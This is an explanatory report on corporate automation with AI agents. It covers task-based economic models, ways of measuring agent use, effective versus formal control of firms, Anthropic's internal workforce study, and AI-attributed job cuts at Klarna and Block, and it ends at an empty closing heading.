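# How companies are automating their work, and what this means for control over corporate goals

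## What it means for a company to automate, and who decides its goals

A company automates when it moves work from people to machines. Factories have done this for two centuries, with looms, presses and robots. Offices now do it with AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model. An agent carries out a task over many steps with little prompting, using tools such as email or a code editor. Automation differs from augmentation, in which a person still does the task with a machine's help. For example, a law firm augments its work when a lawyer asks a chatbot to tidy a contract, and automates it when software drafts, checks and files the contract.

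Automation changes who does a company's work, and it may also change who decides the company's goals, meaning what the company pursues in practice, which can differ from its stated purpose. A firm can automate most of its work while the same few people still set its direction. Managers can also lose track of what the software is doing, even if the firm keeps every employee.

### Tasks, and what happens when machines take them

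Economists who study automation mostly start from tasks. They treat a job as a bundle of tasks, and a machine usually takes over some and leaves the rest. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) sets out the version of this approach that most later work builds on. It was meant for industries and whole economies, but it fits a single firm well enough.

A line from N − 1 to N, whose length is always one, can represent all the tasks a firm has to do. The tasks are ordered from those that suit machines best, on the left, to those where people have the greatest advantage, on the right. Machines do the tasks below a threshold, I, and people do the tasks above it. In the simplest case, where the firm spreads its spending evenly along the line, the labour share (the part of income that goes to workers) is N − I.

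When a firm automates more tasks, machines take over work that people used to do, which is the displacement effect. Production also gets cheaper, so the firm may sell more and need more people for the remaining tasks, which is the productivity effect. The firm can also find new tasks that people do better than machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that automation always lowers the labour share, even when it raises the total demand for workers, while new tasks always raise both. They attribute the slower growth of US employment over the three decades before their paper to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with fewer new tasks and weaker productivity growth.

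Suppose a firm needs 1,000 hours of human work a week, which is 25 people at 40 hours each. It then automates tasks that make up 60% of those hours. That leaves 400 hours of work for people, so if nothing else changes, the firm needs only ten of them. But its costs have fallen, so suppose it cuts its price and sells 2.5 times as much. The human tasks grow with the volume to 2.5 × 400 = 1,000 hours, which is still a full week for all 25 people. The automated tasks grow too, and machines now do work that would have taken people 1,500 hours, or 60% of the total.

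To keep everyone busy, a company must multiply its sales by 1 / (1 − a), where a is the automated share of the hours. That multiple is 2.5 at 60% automation, 5 at 80%, and 20 at 95%. Few markets have room for twentyfold growth, so as automation goes deeper, it becomes harder to believe that rising sales will keep everyone busy.

It also depends on what the machines cost. If wages were the firm's only expense, the machines did their part for half of what people cost, and the firm passed on the whole saving, its price would fall by 30%. To sell 2.5 times as much at that price, the firm would need customers to respond strongly, buying roughly 2.6% more for every 1% off the price. Some of those customers will come from rivals, whose workers will then lose hours that don't appear in the firm's own figures.

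Automation also creates new tasks, because someone has to instruct the machines and check what they produce. These tasks reduce a little how much more the firm has to sell to keep its 25 people busy. If every ten hours' worth of machine work needs one hour of checking, the firm has to sell only about 2.2 times as much. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, about the AI company that makes the Claude models, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) call this instructing and checking "meta-work".

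Managers can also choose whether to reduce headcount when they adopt AI. Microsoft's *2025* (2025), that year's edition of its survey of office work, covers some 9,000 business leaders. Of these, 45% were considering keeping their headcount and using AI as extra labour, and 33% were considering using it to reduce headcount.

### When a task moves

A firm that can automate a task may still have good reason to leave it with a person. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) assign the task to whichever costs less, the AI or the person, once risk is included. The cost of AI includes building the system (spread over the number of times the firm uses it), running it, and the risks of unreliable work, broken rules and a damaged reputation. The cost of a person includes pay, skill, and risks such as mistakes and staff turnover.

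Suppose a person prepares customs forms for $50 each, including the cost of mistakes. An AI agent costs $20,000 to set up and $10 a form to run, and the firm estimates that the risk of errors adds another $25 a form. Over 1,000 forms, set-up adds $20 to each, so the agent costs $55 a form and the firm keeps the person on the task. Over 10,000 forms, set-up adds only $2 to each, so the agent costs $37 and the firm gives it the task, even though the software is no better. If a tougher regulator then raised the risk to $40 a form, the agent would cost $52 and the firm would return the task to the person.

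In the basic version of this model, the cheaper party does the whole task. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, let the firm split the task between AI and people. They argue that getting an AI system to do a task fairly well can be cheap, but making it nearly perfect can cost many times more, because extra data and computing power bring smaller and smaller gains. Once the next improvement would cost more than the wages it saves, the firm stops improving the system and leaves the harder remaining work to people.

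Li and colleagues tested this on computer vision, using 420 tasks that require vision. Firms acting alone could profitably automate work that accounts for about 11% of the wages paid for those tasks, and most of the saving would come from partial automation. The researchers conclude that people and AI will share many tasks permanently. That conclusion looks weaker for AI sold as a service. In the same model, when one supplier spreads its development costs over every firm with the same task, many more tasks become worth automating, and firms that adopt the system typically automate the large majority of the task. Companies can already buy AI agents as a service.

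### Measuring the shift

There are several ways to measure how far a company has automated, and they can give very different results for the same company. The table uses the 25-person firm from above and assumes that its agents work ten times as fast as a person.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People to agents | 25 to 0 | 25 to 1, or 25 to 300 |
| Human hours to hours agents spend running | 1,000 to 0 | 1,000 to 150 |
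| Human hours to hours people would have needed for the machines' work | 1,000 to 0 | 1,000 to 1,500 |
| Share of the original work automated | 0% | 60% |
| Revenue per employee (start = 100) | 100 | 175 |
| Labour share | 100% | 57% |

Companies like to quote the first row, but it is the least informative. The firm's agents run for a combined 150 hours a week, which could mean one agent working almost round the clock or 300 agents working half an hour each.

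Microsoft's 2025 report proposed the "human-agent ratio" as a new metric for managers. The idea is sensible, because a firm with too few agents per person wastes capacity, while too many agents leave people unable to exercise judgment over what the agents do. But Microsoft also sells agents, and its count of active agents can include ones that do very little. *Agents, human agency, and the opportunity for every organization* (2026) reports that the number of active agents on Microsoft's office software rose fifteenfold in a year. An agent counts as active if someone used it on one day out of 28, or if it completed a single run by itself in that time.

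*Outnumbered* (Lazzaro, 2026) reported that ClickUp, which makes software for organising work, had about 3,000 internal agents and 1,300 employees, "a roughly 3:1 ratio". The ratio was actually about 2.3:1. Later that month, ClickUp laid off about 286 people, or 22% of its staff, according to *ClickUp Cuts 22% of Its Workforce and Dangles $1 Million Salaries* (Carey, 2026). With the same 3,000 agents, the ratio would then be almost exactly 3:1. A company can therefore raise its ratio of agents to employees by laying people off, even if the agents do no more work than before.

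Agents vary a great deal, though each counts as one in a company's total. One agent at ClickUp coordinates speakers and schedules for online seminars, and the employee who built it went from one seminar a month to six. Another costs $9 per run and is rarely used. Totals can also vary for the same company. IBTimes UK's *The 50/50 Future* reports that the chief executive of the consultancy McKinsey gave a figure of 20,000 agents in one interview and closer to 25,000 at a trade show, alongside 40,000 people.

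Hours are a better measure, since an idle agent adds nothing to the total if the company counts carefully. By August 2026, agents at Anthropic were logging six hours for every hour an employee worked. But running time understates the work of a fast agent, which may finish in six minutes what takes a person an hour, and overstates the work of a slow or stuck one. ‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’ (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions at Anthropic came from agents waiting for a person to respond, so a figure for agent hours can depend heavily on whether it includes waiting. The measure in the third row of the table avoids both problems, but it requires an estimate of how long a person would have taken, which means little for work that no person would have attempted.

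The share of tasks a company has automated depends on how finely its work is divided. The US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations contains 18,796 tasks, which Li and colleagues note it breaks down into 73,308 smaller activities. A firm that has automated half of its smaller activities may have automated very few full tasks from start to finish. People also tend to lose track of what a percentage measures when they repeat it. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) describes one such case. Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May, and a widely shared post misreported this as 80% of the company's engineers having "moved to agents".

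Revenue per employee is easy to compute from published accounts, which is probably why investors like it. It rises with automation, but it also rises when a firm raises its prices or replaces employees with contractors. Microsoft's 2025 report mentions a founder with no employees who was on course to earn $2 million that year from an AI-powered staffing firm. A staffing firm earns money by finding people for other companies, so that revenue may depend on a good deal of work by people who aren't on the founder's payroll.

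The labour share comes closest to what workers should care about, because it measures how much of the money goes to them. In the example it falls from 100% to 57%, although all 25 people keep their hours and pay. It would also fall if the firm gained the power to charge more, so a fall does not on its own prove that machines are the cause. The labour share also changes slowly, and many companies do not publish enough wage data for outsiders to calculate it.

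### Who steers a company

These figures don't show who decides a company's goals. Banerjee and colleagues state that their model leaves out how a firm divides decision rights and accountability between people and AI. Determining who decides the goals requires a list of the people who can influence a company and what each of them can do.

- Owners, which in most companies means shareholders, elect the directors and vote on mergers and changes to the company's basic rules. They can also sell. In a large listed company most of them hold too little to influence anything alone, unless a founder has kept special shares with extra votes.
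- Directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive, approve strategy and large deals, and owe the company legal duties. They usually meet only a few times a year and rely on papers that management has prepared.
- Managers decide nearly everything else, including budgets, hiring, prices and whom to promote. Much of what a company pursues in practice comes out of those decisions.
- Staff have few formal rights over direction in most countries. Germany is an exception, since employees there fill half the supervisory board seats in companies with more than 2,000 workers, although the chair, normally from the owners' side, can break a tie. Everywhere, staff can refuse to do something, do it slowly, leave, or tell a regulator or a journalist.
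- Customers cannot vote, but they can stop buying. This works well when they have somewhere else to go.
- Legislators, regulators and courts can ban a product, fine a company, demand its records or, in the extreme, dissolve it. They mostly set limits and leave the choice of goals within those limits to others.

Formal control is the legal right to decide, and on this list it belongs mainly to owners and directors. Effective control is the ability to know what the company is doing and to change it. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole made much the same distinction in 1997, between formal and real authority. A boss who has formal authority but lacks information will usually approve whatever a better-informed subordinate proposes, so the subordinate in effect makes the decision.

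The underlying issue is what economists call the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you, and knows more than you do, to pursue your aims. "Agent" here means anyone who acts for someone else, not specifically an AI agent. A company is a chain of these relationships, in which shareholders depend on directors, directors depend on the chief executive, and so on down to the most junior employees. Companies manage the problem with bonuses, audits and the threat of dismissal.

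AI agents add another layer of delegation, and only some of the methods companies use to control people work on them. A company can't motivate a program with a bonus, but it can keep a complete log of what the program did, rerun it on the same case, and block certain actions outright. ClickUp, for example, prevents its agents from deleting anything or releasing code into the live product, and keeps a chart that names the employee responsible for each agent.

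The company's chief executive, Zeb Evans, has gone further with his own work. According to Lazzaro, Evans no longer reads his email, the company's chat threads or its project dashboards. An agent goes through them, decides what he needs to know and sends it to him laid out like a newspaper. Employees who want a decision from him must first work through the problem with another agent that stands in for him.

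Evans still has full formal control and could switch both agents off tomorrow. But his effective control now depends on what the first agent selects for him. If it regularly leaves out a certain kind of complaint, he has no reason to ask about it. Executives have always had assistants who filter what reaches them, and Evans could check the agent's digest against his inbox more easily than he could check a chief of staff's memory, but only if he takes the time to do it. Microsoft's 2026 report raises the questions of who reviews an agent's performance and who may change the workflows it runs. A firm can have a name written down for both even if nobody has checked the agent's work in months.

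Automation can also change whether staff are able to stop the firm by walking out. In the task model example, the 25 people still work 1,000 hours a week, and machines do more than they do. A walkout would still stop the firm if every sale depends on the tasks left to staff, but it would stop very little if those tasks are mostly checks that management could skip for a month. The ratio of machine hours to human hours is the same in both cases.

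## Six hours of AI work for every human hour at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic published a 20-page study of its own workforce by Wilmers and colleagues. They see the company as a possible leading indicator for the rest of the economy, because its staff have rebuilt most of their routines around AI. They also had access to records that outsiders almost never get. 박정환's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, lists employment records, logs of AI use, output figures for several types of job, staff surveys, calendars, Slack message patterns, and interviewers' scorecards for thousands of people hired since 2024. The researchers also interviewed 17 employees.

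### How Anthropic counted the hours

Anthropic measured the agents' hours in its six-to-one figure but estimated the human hours by multiplying headcount by an assumed 40 hours a week. For agents, it added up the running time of sessions that employees started and directed themselves, including the time a model spent generating text and using tools. Time worked by helper agents counted too. *看完Anthropic内部工作报告，真替应届生捏把汗* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, points out that three agents that each work for an hour therefore log three hours. The six-to-one ratio also doesn't mean that agents produce six times as much as people.

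In August 2026 the ratio in the research department was 19 to one. Assuming a 40-hour working week, the company-wide ratio of six to one means 240 agent hours a week for each employee. That is an average of one or two agents running at any moment of the day or night for each employee, and four or five for each researcher. If Anthropic's staff average 50 hours a week, the company-wide ratio falls to 4.8 to one.

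The August figure excludes fully autonomous agents, which run without an employee directing them. An earlier figure includes them. 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* explains that in March 2026 autonomous and employee-directed agents together passed human hours for the first time. The two figures therefore come from different counts, and the August ratio for all agents must have been higher than six to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which summarises coverage in the Guardian, dates the crossover to May, possibly because that is when employee-directed agents alone passed human hours.

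It is less clear how much idle time the six hours include. The count excludes waits of more than 30 minutes, such as an agent waiting overnight for an answer, but may include shorter ones. Agents spend 80% of session time waiting for a person. If that share also applied to the hours Anthropic counted, the agents would have worked only 1.2 hours per human hour. The real figure is probably higher, since the 80% may include long waits that the count excludes, but it could still be well below six.

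### Five times the code

The researchers measured output in contracts for lawyers, closed deals for sales staff, invoices for the staff who pay them, and commits for engineers. A commit is a batch of changes that an engineer saves to the shared code. By mid-2026, commits per engineer had risen to 5.1 times their December 2025 level. Output per person also rose in the other three jobs. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes the researchers' warning that more code isn't necessarily better code and may not help the business.

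To find out how much of the rise came from agents, the researchers compared 192 engineers who adopted them with 74 who did not. An engineer counted as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions. The researchers compared each engineer's output across months and subtracted the changes shared by everyone in a given month. If adopters went from 1,000 lines of new code a month to 3,000 while the others went from 1,000 to 1,500, this method would attribute 1,500 of the adopters' 2,000 extra lines to agents. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* reports that the actual adopters added much more code after they started using agents.

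This is a reasonable design. Comparing the adopters with their own past removes any difference that existed because they were always faster engineers, and comparing them with the other 74 removes any speedup that everyone at Anthropic shared, such as one from a deadline or a better model.

The comparison's weak point is that engineers chose when to adopt agents. Someone about to start a large project has good reason to adopt them that month, but would have written more code then anyway. The comparison counts all of that code as an effect of the agents. The 74 others could also distort the result if they spent more time reviewing the adopters' code, because they would then write less of their own and the gap between the groups would widen. The researchers acknowledge that adoption was not random. Anthropic could have given agents to a random half of its engineers first, but the rest would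 have had to wait, at a company where one employee described constant pressure to use Claude for everything, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

The researchers also checked the code's quality by comparing what agents wrote with what people wrote by hand, using code that the same person had committed to the same folder in the same month. They measured how much of each was deleted within 90 days, how much was deleted to fix a bug, and how much was reversed outright. They also counted signs of corner-cutting, such as notes to fix something later. Agents' code was deleted or reversed no more often than human code.

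That is better evidence than most companies have, though it leaves some doubt. Engineers decide what to hand over to AI, and may keep the awkward parts for themselves. People also remove only the faults they notice, so bad code could survive because nobody looked at it again. And an equal rate of faults still means more faults when there is more code. If two in every 100 commits are bad, an engineer who goes from 100 commits to 500 leaves ten bad ones instead of two.

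Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, argues that faster coding can raise output only so far if the rest of the job takes as long as before. Suppose each commit used to take an hour, with 30 minutes for writing the code and 30 for deciding what to build and checking the result. If agents cut the writing time to zero, the engineer could still make only two commits an hour. The fivefold rise would mean five commits an hour, which leaves 12 minutes for each. So unless the commits got smaller, either agents also took over much of the deciding and checking, or people now do less of it per commit.

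### Waiting for a person

Agents now work so fast that they have to wait for people. Wilmers and colleagues call human attention "the bottleneck", and this waiting is their main evidence. But a company loses much less when too many agents are waiting than when too many people are, because agents draw no salary. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

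Hochstein, who writes about software failures, interprets the study using cognitive systems engineering, a branch of safety science that developed in the early 1980s as computers took over control of dangerous machinery. The field's central finding is that automation changes the work people do rather than simply reducing it. Some of the resulting work is new, and nobody has trained for it.

The new work at Anthropic is meta-work, such as planning or reviewing other agents' work, building a dashboard to monitor them, or writing instructions for Claude to reuse. Its share of employees' interactive sessions with Claude rose from 10% to 22%, and it reached 29% in the infrastructure department. An automatic classifier produced these figures from a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries. The 22% is a share of sessions, though some news coverage reported it as a share of working time. An employee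 might run ten short sessions to set up agents and then spend the afternoon talking to a customer.

Engineers also write specifications for groups of agents and have one agent review another's work. One engineer gave a team of agents a performance review to find out where communication between them had gone wrong. Hochstein calls most of this management. The comparison holds up quite well, except that a manager's staff usually know when not to interrupt, and agents are bad at judging this. One engineer compared them to children who demand help with a juice box as urgently as they would for a bleeding finger. *Ten challenges for making automation a "team player"*, a paper by Gary Klein, David Woods and others that Hochstein cites, argued more than 20 years ago that a machine needs some idea of what its human colleagues know and intend to work well with them. An agent that doesn't know what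 an engineer is busy with can't judge whether an interruption is worth it.

The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Growth explains part of that, because bigger companies hold more meetings and Anthropic has hired heavily in sales, finance and recruiting. But meeting time also rose by 16% among technical staff who don't manage anyone. The researchers think engineers now spend more of their time on strategy, which people have to discuss.

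The division of labour has changed in other departments too. A salesperson with no programming background used AI to build a dashboard in three or four hours. In spring 2026, a team that wrote short text for Anthropic's website, including the greetings on Claude's home page, began using AI to write it. Its members then moved to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Employees with at least a year at the company were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month in 2026 than in 2025.

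### Fewer beginners in a company that tripled

Anthropic tripled in size in a year, to more than 3,500 people, and hired more technical staff than before. But between early 2025 and mid-2026, the share of juniors fell from 27% to 9% among technical hires, and from 21% to 14% among all technical staff. By the end of that period, only 6% of Anthropic's technical job adverts were for juniors.

The number of junior technical staff can rise even as their share falls. Token Runner gives the technical share of all staff as 61% before and 56% after. With those figures, a company that grew from 1,000 people to 3,000 would go from about 128 junior technical staff to about 235. Anthropic still hires beginners, but its growth may not have created more openings for them. If technical hiring had tripled along with the company, 9% of the larger intake would be as many people as 27% of the smaller one.

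There is decent evidence that AI caused much of the change. In January 2026, the teams in core technical departments that used Claude most began to discuss needing fewer juniors, and by April engineering and research teams had given junior posts a lower priority. In a survey that month, about a third of managers in machine learning and a fifth in software engineering reported hiring less because of AI. Outside the technical departments, the junior share of new hires barely changed, at 26%. That share should also have fallen if the whole company had come to prefer experienced hires. Anthropic's rapid growth and fame could still explain some of the drop, because it can now attract senior engineers who would have turned it down two years earlier.

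Interviewers' scorecards reflect the same trend, increasingly stressing autonomy and judgment over technical expertise and the ability to carry out defined tasks. Beginners have traditionally started with defined tasks, which are what agents do best. This is the displacement effect from the task model, and it falls mostly on beginners. Anthropic's growth more than offset the effect on total jobs, but most of the new jobs in technical departments went to experienced people.

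Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the arrangement "shortsighted," according to Bot Mutiny, which cites the Guardian. Hochstein argues that senior engineers start out as junior ones, so an industry that stops hiring juniors will eventually run short of seniors. Anthropic can hire people trained at other companies, but only while those companies keep training them. The juniors who are hired may also learn less from their colleagues. In an earlier Anthropic study, published in December 2025, one employee regretted that junior staff came with questions less often.

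Anthropic's response is to give staff shares in the company, track which jobs are at risk, and move people into new roles before their old ones disappear. These measures help current employees, but the researchers admit that none directly addresses the slowdown in junior hiring. They also call for government retraining and income support. The pattern is probably not unique to Anthropic, since *Working with AI* (Anthropic, 2026) found few layoffs but reduced hiring in interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Reduced hiring also means fewer employees who can object to a company's decisions or threaten to leave.

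### What staff approve without reading

The researchers estimated how long it would take to read everything the agents write by converting the output of employees' sessions into words and assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute. For non-technical staff, reading a week of output would take about half the working week. The figures Hochstein reports show that this average covers very different departments.

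| Department | Hours to read a week of agents' output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

Engineers cannot read all of this, because it would take them more than the 168 hours in a week. An engineer who read for ten hours a week would get through about 2% of it. These figures cover only the sessions that employees run themselves, not what autonomous agents write.

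Much of this text doesn't need to be read. Agents produce running notes and drafts that they discard, and a lawyer who asks for a contract needs to read only the final version. Engineers can test code without reading every line, and managers have always approved work they hadn't read in full. But it is hard to know which parts someone should read.

Suppose a finance team's agents produce 1,000 documents a week, and someone reads 20 of them at random. If 100 of the documents contain a mistake, the reader has an 88% chance of finding at least one. If only one document contains a mistake, the chance of reading it is 2%, however expensive the mistake is. Spot checks can therefore show whether work is sound on average, but they are likely to miss a single bad payment.

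People therefore need help deciding where to look, and at Anthropic that help sometimes comes from another agent. One engineer has an AI assistant that first sorts through requests from the other agents. This carries the same risk as the digest that ClickUp's chief executive relies on.

Some of the unread work may also be harder to check than code, where a fault often shows up when the program runs. The researchers measured quality for code, but only volume for contracts, invoices and sales. A lawyer who approves a bad clause may not find out for years, and deleting it then would need the other side's agreement.

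Formal control of Anthropic still depends on its ownership, and so far agents have mostly taken over the work of carrying out decisions. People still choose the projects, and if the researchers are right about the meetings, they spend more time on that than before. But agents increasingly prepare the information people use to make those choices. Anthropic also now has 17 engineers for each product manager, whose main job is deciding what a product should do, and the ratio has been rising. Hochstein found this surprising, since a company that can build things faster should need more people to work out what to build.

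Employees have adapted partly by doing more of their work in the open. The study describes private work, in unlogged meetings and direct messages, as "invisible, confusing, and discouraged in an AI-heavy workplace". Working in the open presumably helps agents, which can use only recorded information. It also gives managers a fuller record of what their staff do and say, so the same change could increase managers' control over employees while reducing everyone's control over what the agents produce.

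Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a public measure of how well people oversee agents' actions and can intervene in them, which would be more useful than a count of agent hours. It would accompany measures of how much AI research is done by AI and how the company divides its computing power.

### A study by the company that sells the agents

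Anthropic stands to benefit from these results, and it published them shortly before an expected stock-market listing. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, told the Guardian that the study reads like the work of a company that wants investment, and that it lacks an assessment by independent auditors. Anthropic released totals and charts without the underlying data, so nobody outside the company can repeat the analysis.

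Anthropic has a stake in how these numbers look, but they could still be accurate, and some are awkward for the company. A company trying only to impress customers probably wouldn't disclose that its agents produce more than staff can read. Simple counts, such as the share of new hires who are junior, deserve more trust than the claim that agents caused the rise in output. The count of agent hours deserves a level of trust between the two, because Anthropic chose what to include.

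The study's comparison of revenue per employee makes Anthropic look better than it should. In its fifth year, Anthropic's revenue per employee was two to four times that of Google and Meta at the same age, adjusted for inflation, but this measure leaves out the enormous sums Anthropic spends on computing power.

Anthropic's workforce is also unusual. Its employees expect AI to be able to do 75% of their work in four years, while 爱范儿 puts the figure for American workers in general at 28%. People who expect that much from AI will probably try it on more tasks and put up with more of its failures. Much of their work is also software, where agents are strong and tests can catch many mistakes. A hospital or a building firm that bought the same agents could get very different results.

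METR has since made the kind of outside assessment that Posada found missing, but it assessed the pace of AI research rather than employment. Between August and October 2026, a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

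A doubling would be a large effect, but far smaller than the fivefold rise in commits. The figures don't conflict, because they measure different things. Much of the extra code may go into work that contributes little to the models, or researchers may be waiting for something other than code, such as computing power for experiments.

Outsiders also can't easily examine METR's evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but readers have to take much of the reasoning behind them on trust.

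## Staff cuts attributed to AI at Klarna and Block

Anthropic automated while it was tripling in size, so the people who lost out were mostly entry-level workers it never hired. Klarna and Block shrank, and both attributed this to AI. Klarna, a Swedish lender that offers shoppers payment in instalments, let its workforce shrink gradually over several years. Block is the American company behind the payment app Cash App and Square, which sells card readers and software to small businesses. It announced in a single day that it would cut more than 4,000 jobs.

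### An assistant that did the work of 700 people

In February 2024 Klarna announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, or two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said this equaled the work of 700 full-time agents. It also reported that customers were resolving their problems in under two minutes, down from 11, and expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

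The figure of 700 depends on how long people would have taken to handle each conversation. Seven hundred people working 160 hours a month could spend about three minutes on each of 2.3 million conversations. If each conversation had needed 11 minutes of one person's full attention, the assistant would have replaced about 2,600 people. Klarna may have assumed that a human agent handles several chats at once, or that many conversations were very simple.

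Few of those 700 people would have been on Klarna's payroll, because outsourcing firms employed most of its customer service agents. The assistant mainly reduced how much work Klarna bought from those firms. People often conflate this with the fall in Klarna's own headcount, which is separate.

Klarna had about 5,500 employees at the end of 2022 and about 3,400 two years later. By late 2025 it had halved its headcount in three years by freezing hiring and using AI in place of people who left, according to Entrepreneur's *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half*. Attrition on that scale is plausible, since Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, has said that 15% to 20% of staff leave in a normal year. At 20%, a company of 5,500 that replaced nobody would have about 2,800 employees after three years.

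However, Klarna's count starts just after an ordinary round of layoffs. The company dismissed about 10% of its staff in May 2022, and investors cut its valuation from $45.6 billion to $6.7 billion that summer, both before ChatGPT came out in November. The same pressure to save money would have given Klarna good reason to leave jobs unfilled in 2023, whether or not AI could do the work.

Entrepreneur reports that average pay at Klarna rose by 60%, so a workforce half the size now costs about 80% as much as before. Revenue grew by 108% between the third quarters of 2022 and 2025, according to Payment Expert's *Klarna posts record sales but slips back into loss* (2025). The share of revenue spent on wages therefore fell by roughly 60%. Some of the rise in average pay may come from lower-paid people leaving without being replaced, rather than from raises.

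### Klarna hires people again

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost when organising its customer service, which had lowered quality. He wanted customers always to be able to reach a person. Klarna began a trial in which people would answer customers from home at hours they chose, which he compared to Uber. He hoped to attract students and people in rural areas.

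Many people took this as a retreat from AI, but Klarna kept using the assistant. On an earnings call that November, Siemiatkowski said that it was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved about $60 million, according to CXM (2025). That is a rise of 22%, while the number of Klarna customers grew by 31% in a year, from 87 million to 114 million, according to Entrepreneur. The assistant may therefore have been handling about the same share of a larger volume. Klarna had also given the figure of 700 in February 2024, so its estimate had not changed in the assistant's first year.

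The savings are also hard to interpret. Dividing $60 million by 853 gives about $70,000 per agent, which seems high for a year of outsourced call-centre work. The total may cover more than one year or include savings other than wages.

Klarna lost $95 million in the third quarter of 2025, which Entrepreneur attributes to the accounting standards Klarna had to adopt after listing its shares in the US. Its results have since improved. Klarna (2026) reported second-quarter revenue of $1.042 billion, up 27%, and adjusted operating income of $91 million, about three times the figure a year earlier. Siemiatkowski attributed the quarter's results to customers using Klarna for more of their everyday spending. Automation may have kept costs down during that growth, but the change in customers' spending is a separate cause of higher profit.

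### Block cuts more than 4,000 jobs

On 26 February 2026, Block's co-founder and chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that the company would go from more than 10,000 employees to fewer than 6,000. "We're not making this decision because we're in trouble," he wrote. He argued that AI tools now allowed a much smaller team to do more. He also said he preferred one large cut to several small ones because repeated rounds damage morale and trust.

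Block had already cut staff several times. Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, which draws on reporting by Business Insider, traces the cuts to late 2023, when Block had 13,000 employees and Dorsey admitted that the company had grown far faster than its business. Block cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and another 931 in March 2025.

Dorsey has since given another reason for the 2026 cut. Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026) reports him saying that the chain of command was slowing information down and that he wants a company with fewer bosses. Managers spend much of their week finding out what one group is doing and telling another. Dorsey plans to have AI take over that coordination, using the records employees leave as they work.

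In his first-quarter letter to shareholders, included in Block's *Form 8-K* (2026), Dorsey says he thinks this is possible because Block's staff mostly work remotely, so their decisions, designs and progress already exist in a form that software can read. In July the company released Buzz, a workplace chat system that gives each AI agent its own account and permissions and logs everything the agent does. PYMNTS's *Dorsey's Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees* (2026) adds that the agents can post messages, review code and start routine tasks.

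The letter also reports that by early April, a tool called Builderbot was making 15% of the changes to Block's live code, with a person stepping in only to approve the release. It says that Builderbot and other AI tools reviewed more than 90% of proposed changes, and that code changes per engineer had risen to more than 2.5 times their January level.

Total output rose by less than output per engineer, because there were fewer engineers. If engineering shrank by 40%, like the rest of the company, 2.5 times as many changes per engineer would be only 1.5 times as many overall. The average per engineer would also have risen without AI if Block mostly dismissed the engineers who changed the least code.

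Block also reports evidence on quality. The rate of incidents after a code change fell by more than 70% in a year, and by more than 40% from the previous quarter. This is encouraging, but the rate would also fall if AI led engineers to split their work into smaller changes, each less likely to cause an incident. Dorsey credits both AI and a wider effort to improve reliability.

### Higher profit and another round of cuts

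The restructuring ended in the second quarter. Block's gross profit (revenue minus the direct costs of its services) was about $3.16 billion that quarter, calculated by subtracting the other quarters from the full-year forecast in 品傳媒's *Block第三季比特幣毛利年減5成 Cash App降費拖累、全年財測上調* (2026). In August, Dorsey told investors that Block now released products faster and that other businesses could copy its approach (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*).

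Block's gross profit reached $3.24 billion in the third quarter, up 22% on a year earlier. Adjusted operating income, which excludes restructuring and certain legal costs, rose from $480 million to $923 million. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes that rise almost entirely to Cash App's lending. Block made $19 billion of new consumer loans in the quarter, 40% more than a year earlier.

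Lending probably doesn't explain quite that much. Block expects the February cuts to save $800 million to $900 million a year, or $200 million to $225 million a quarter. If that estimate is right, lower staff costs could account for about half of the $443 million rise. But Block would have saved the same amount on wages even if AI had taken over none of the laid-off employees' work.

On 4 November, the day after publishing these results, Block told more employees that it was cutting their jobs. Baller Alert reports that the cuts affected customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content, and that Block did not disclose how many people would leave. Eight months earlier, Dorsey had argued for a single cut to avoid repeated rounds of layoffs.

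The internal notice referred to "using better tools to handle routine tasks" and moving staff to more complex work, but didn't mention AI by name. It described automation more specifically than Dorsey's February announcement did, because it named the departments and the kind of task that software would take over.

### Gross profit per employee

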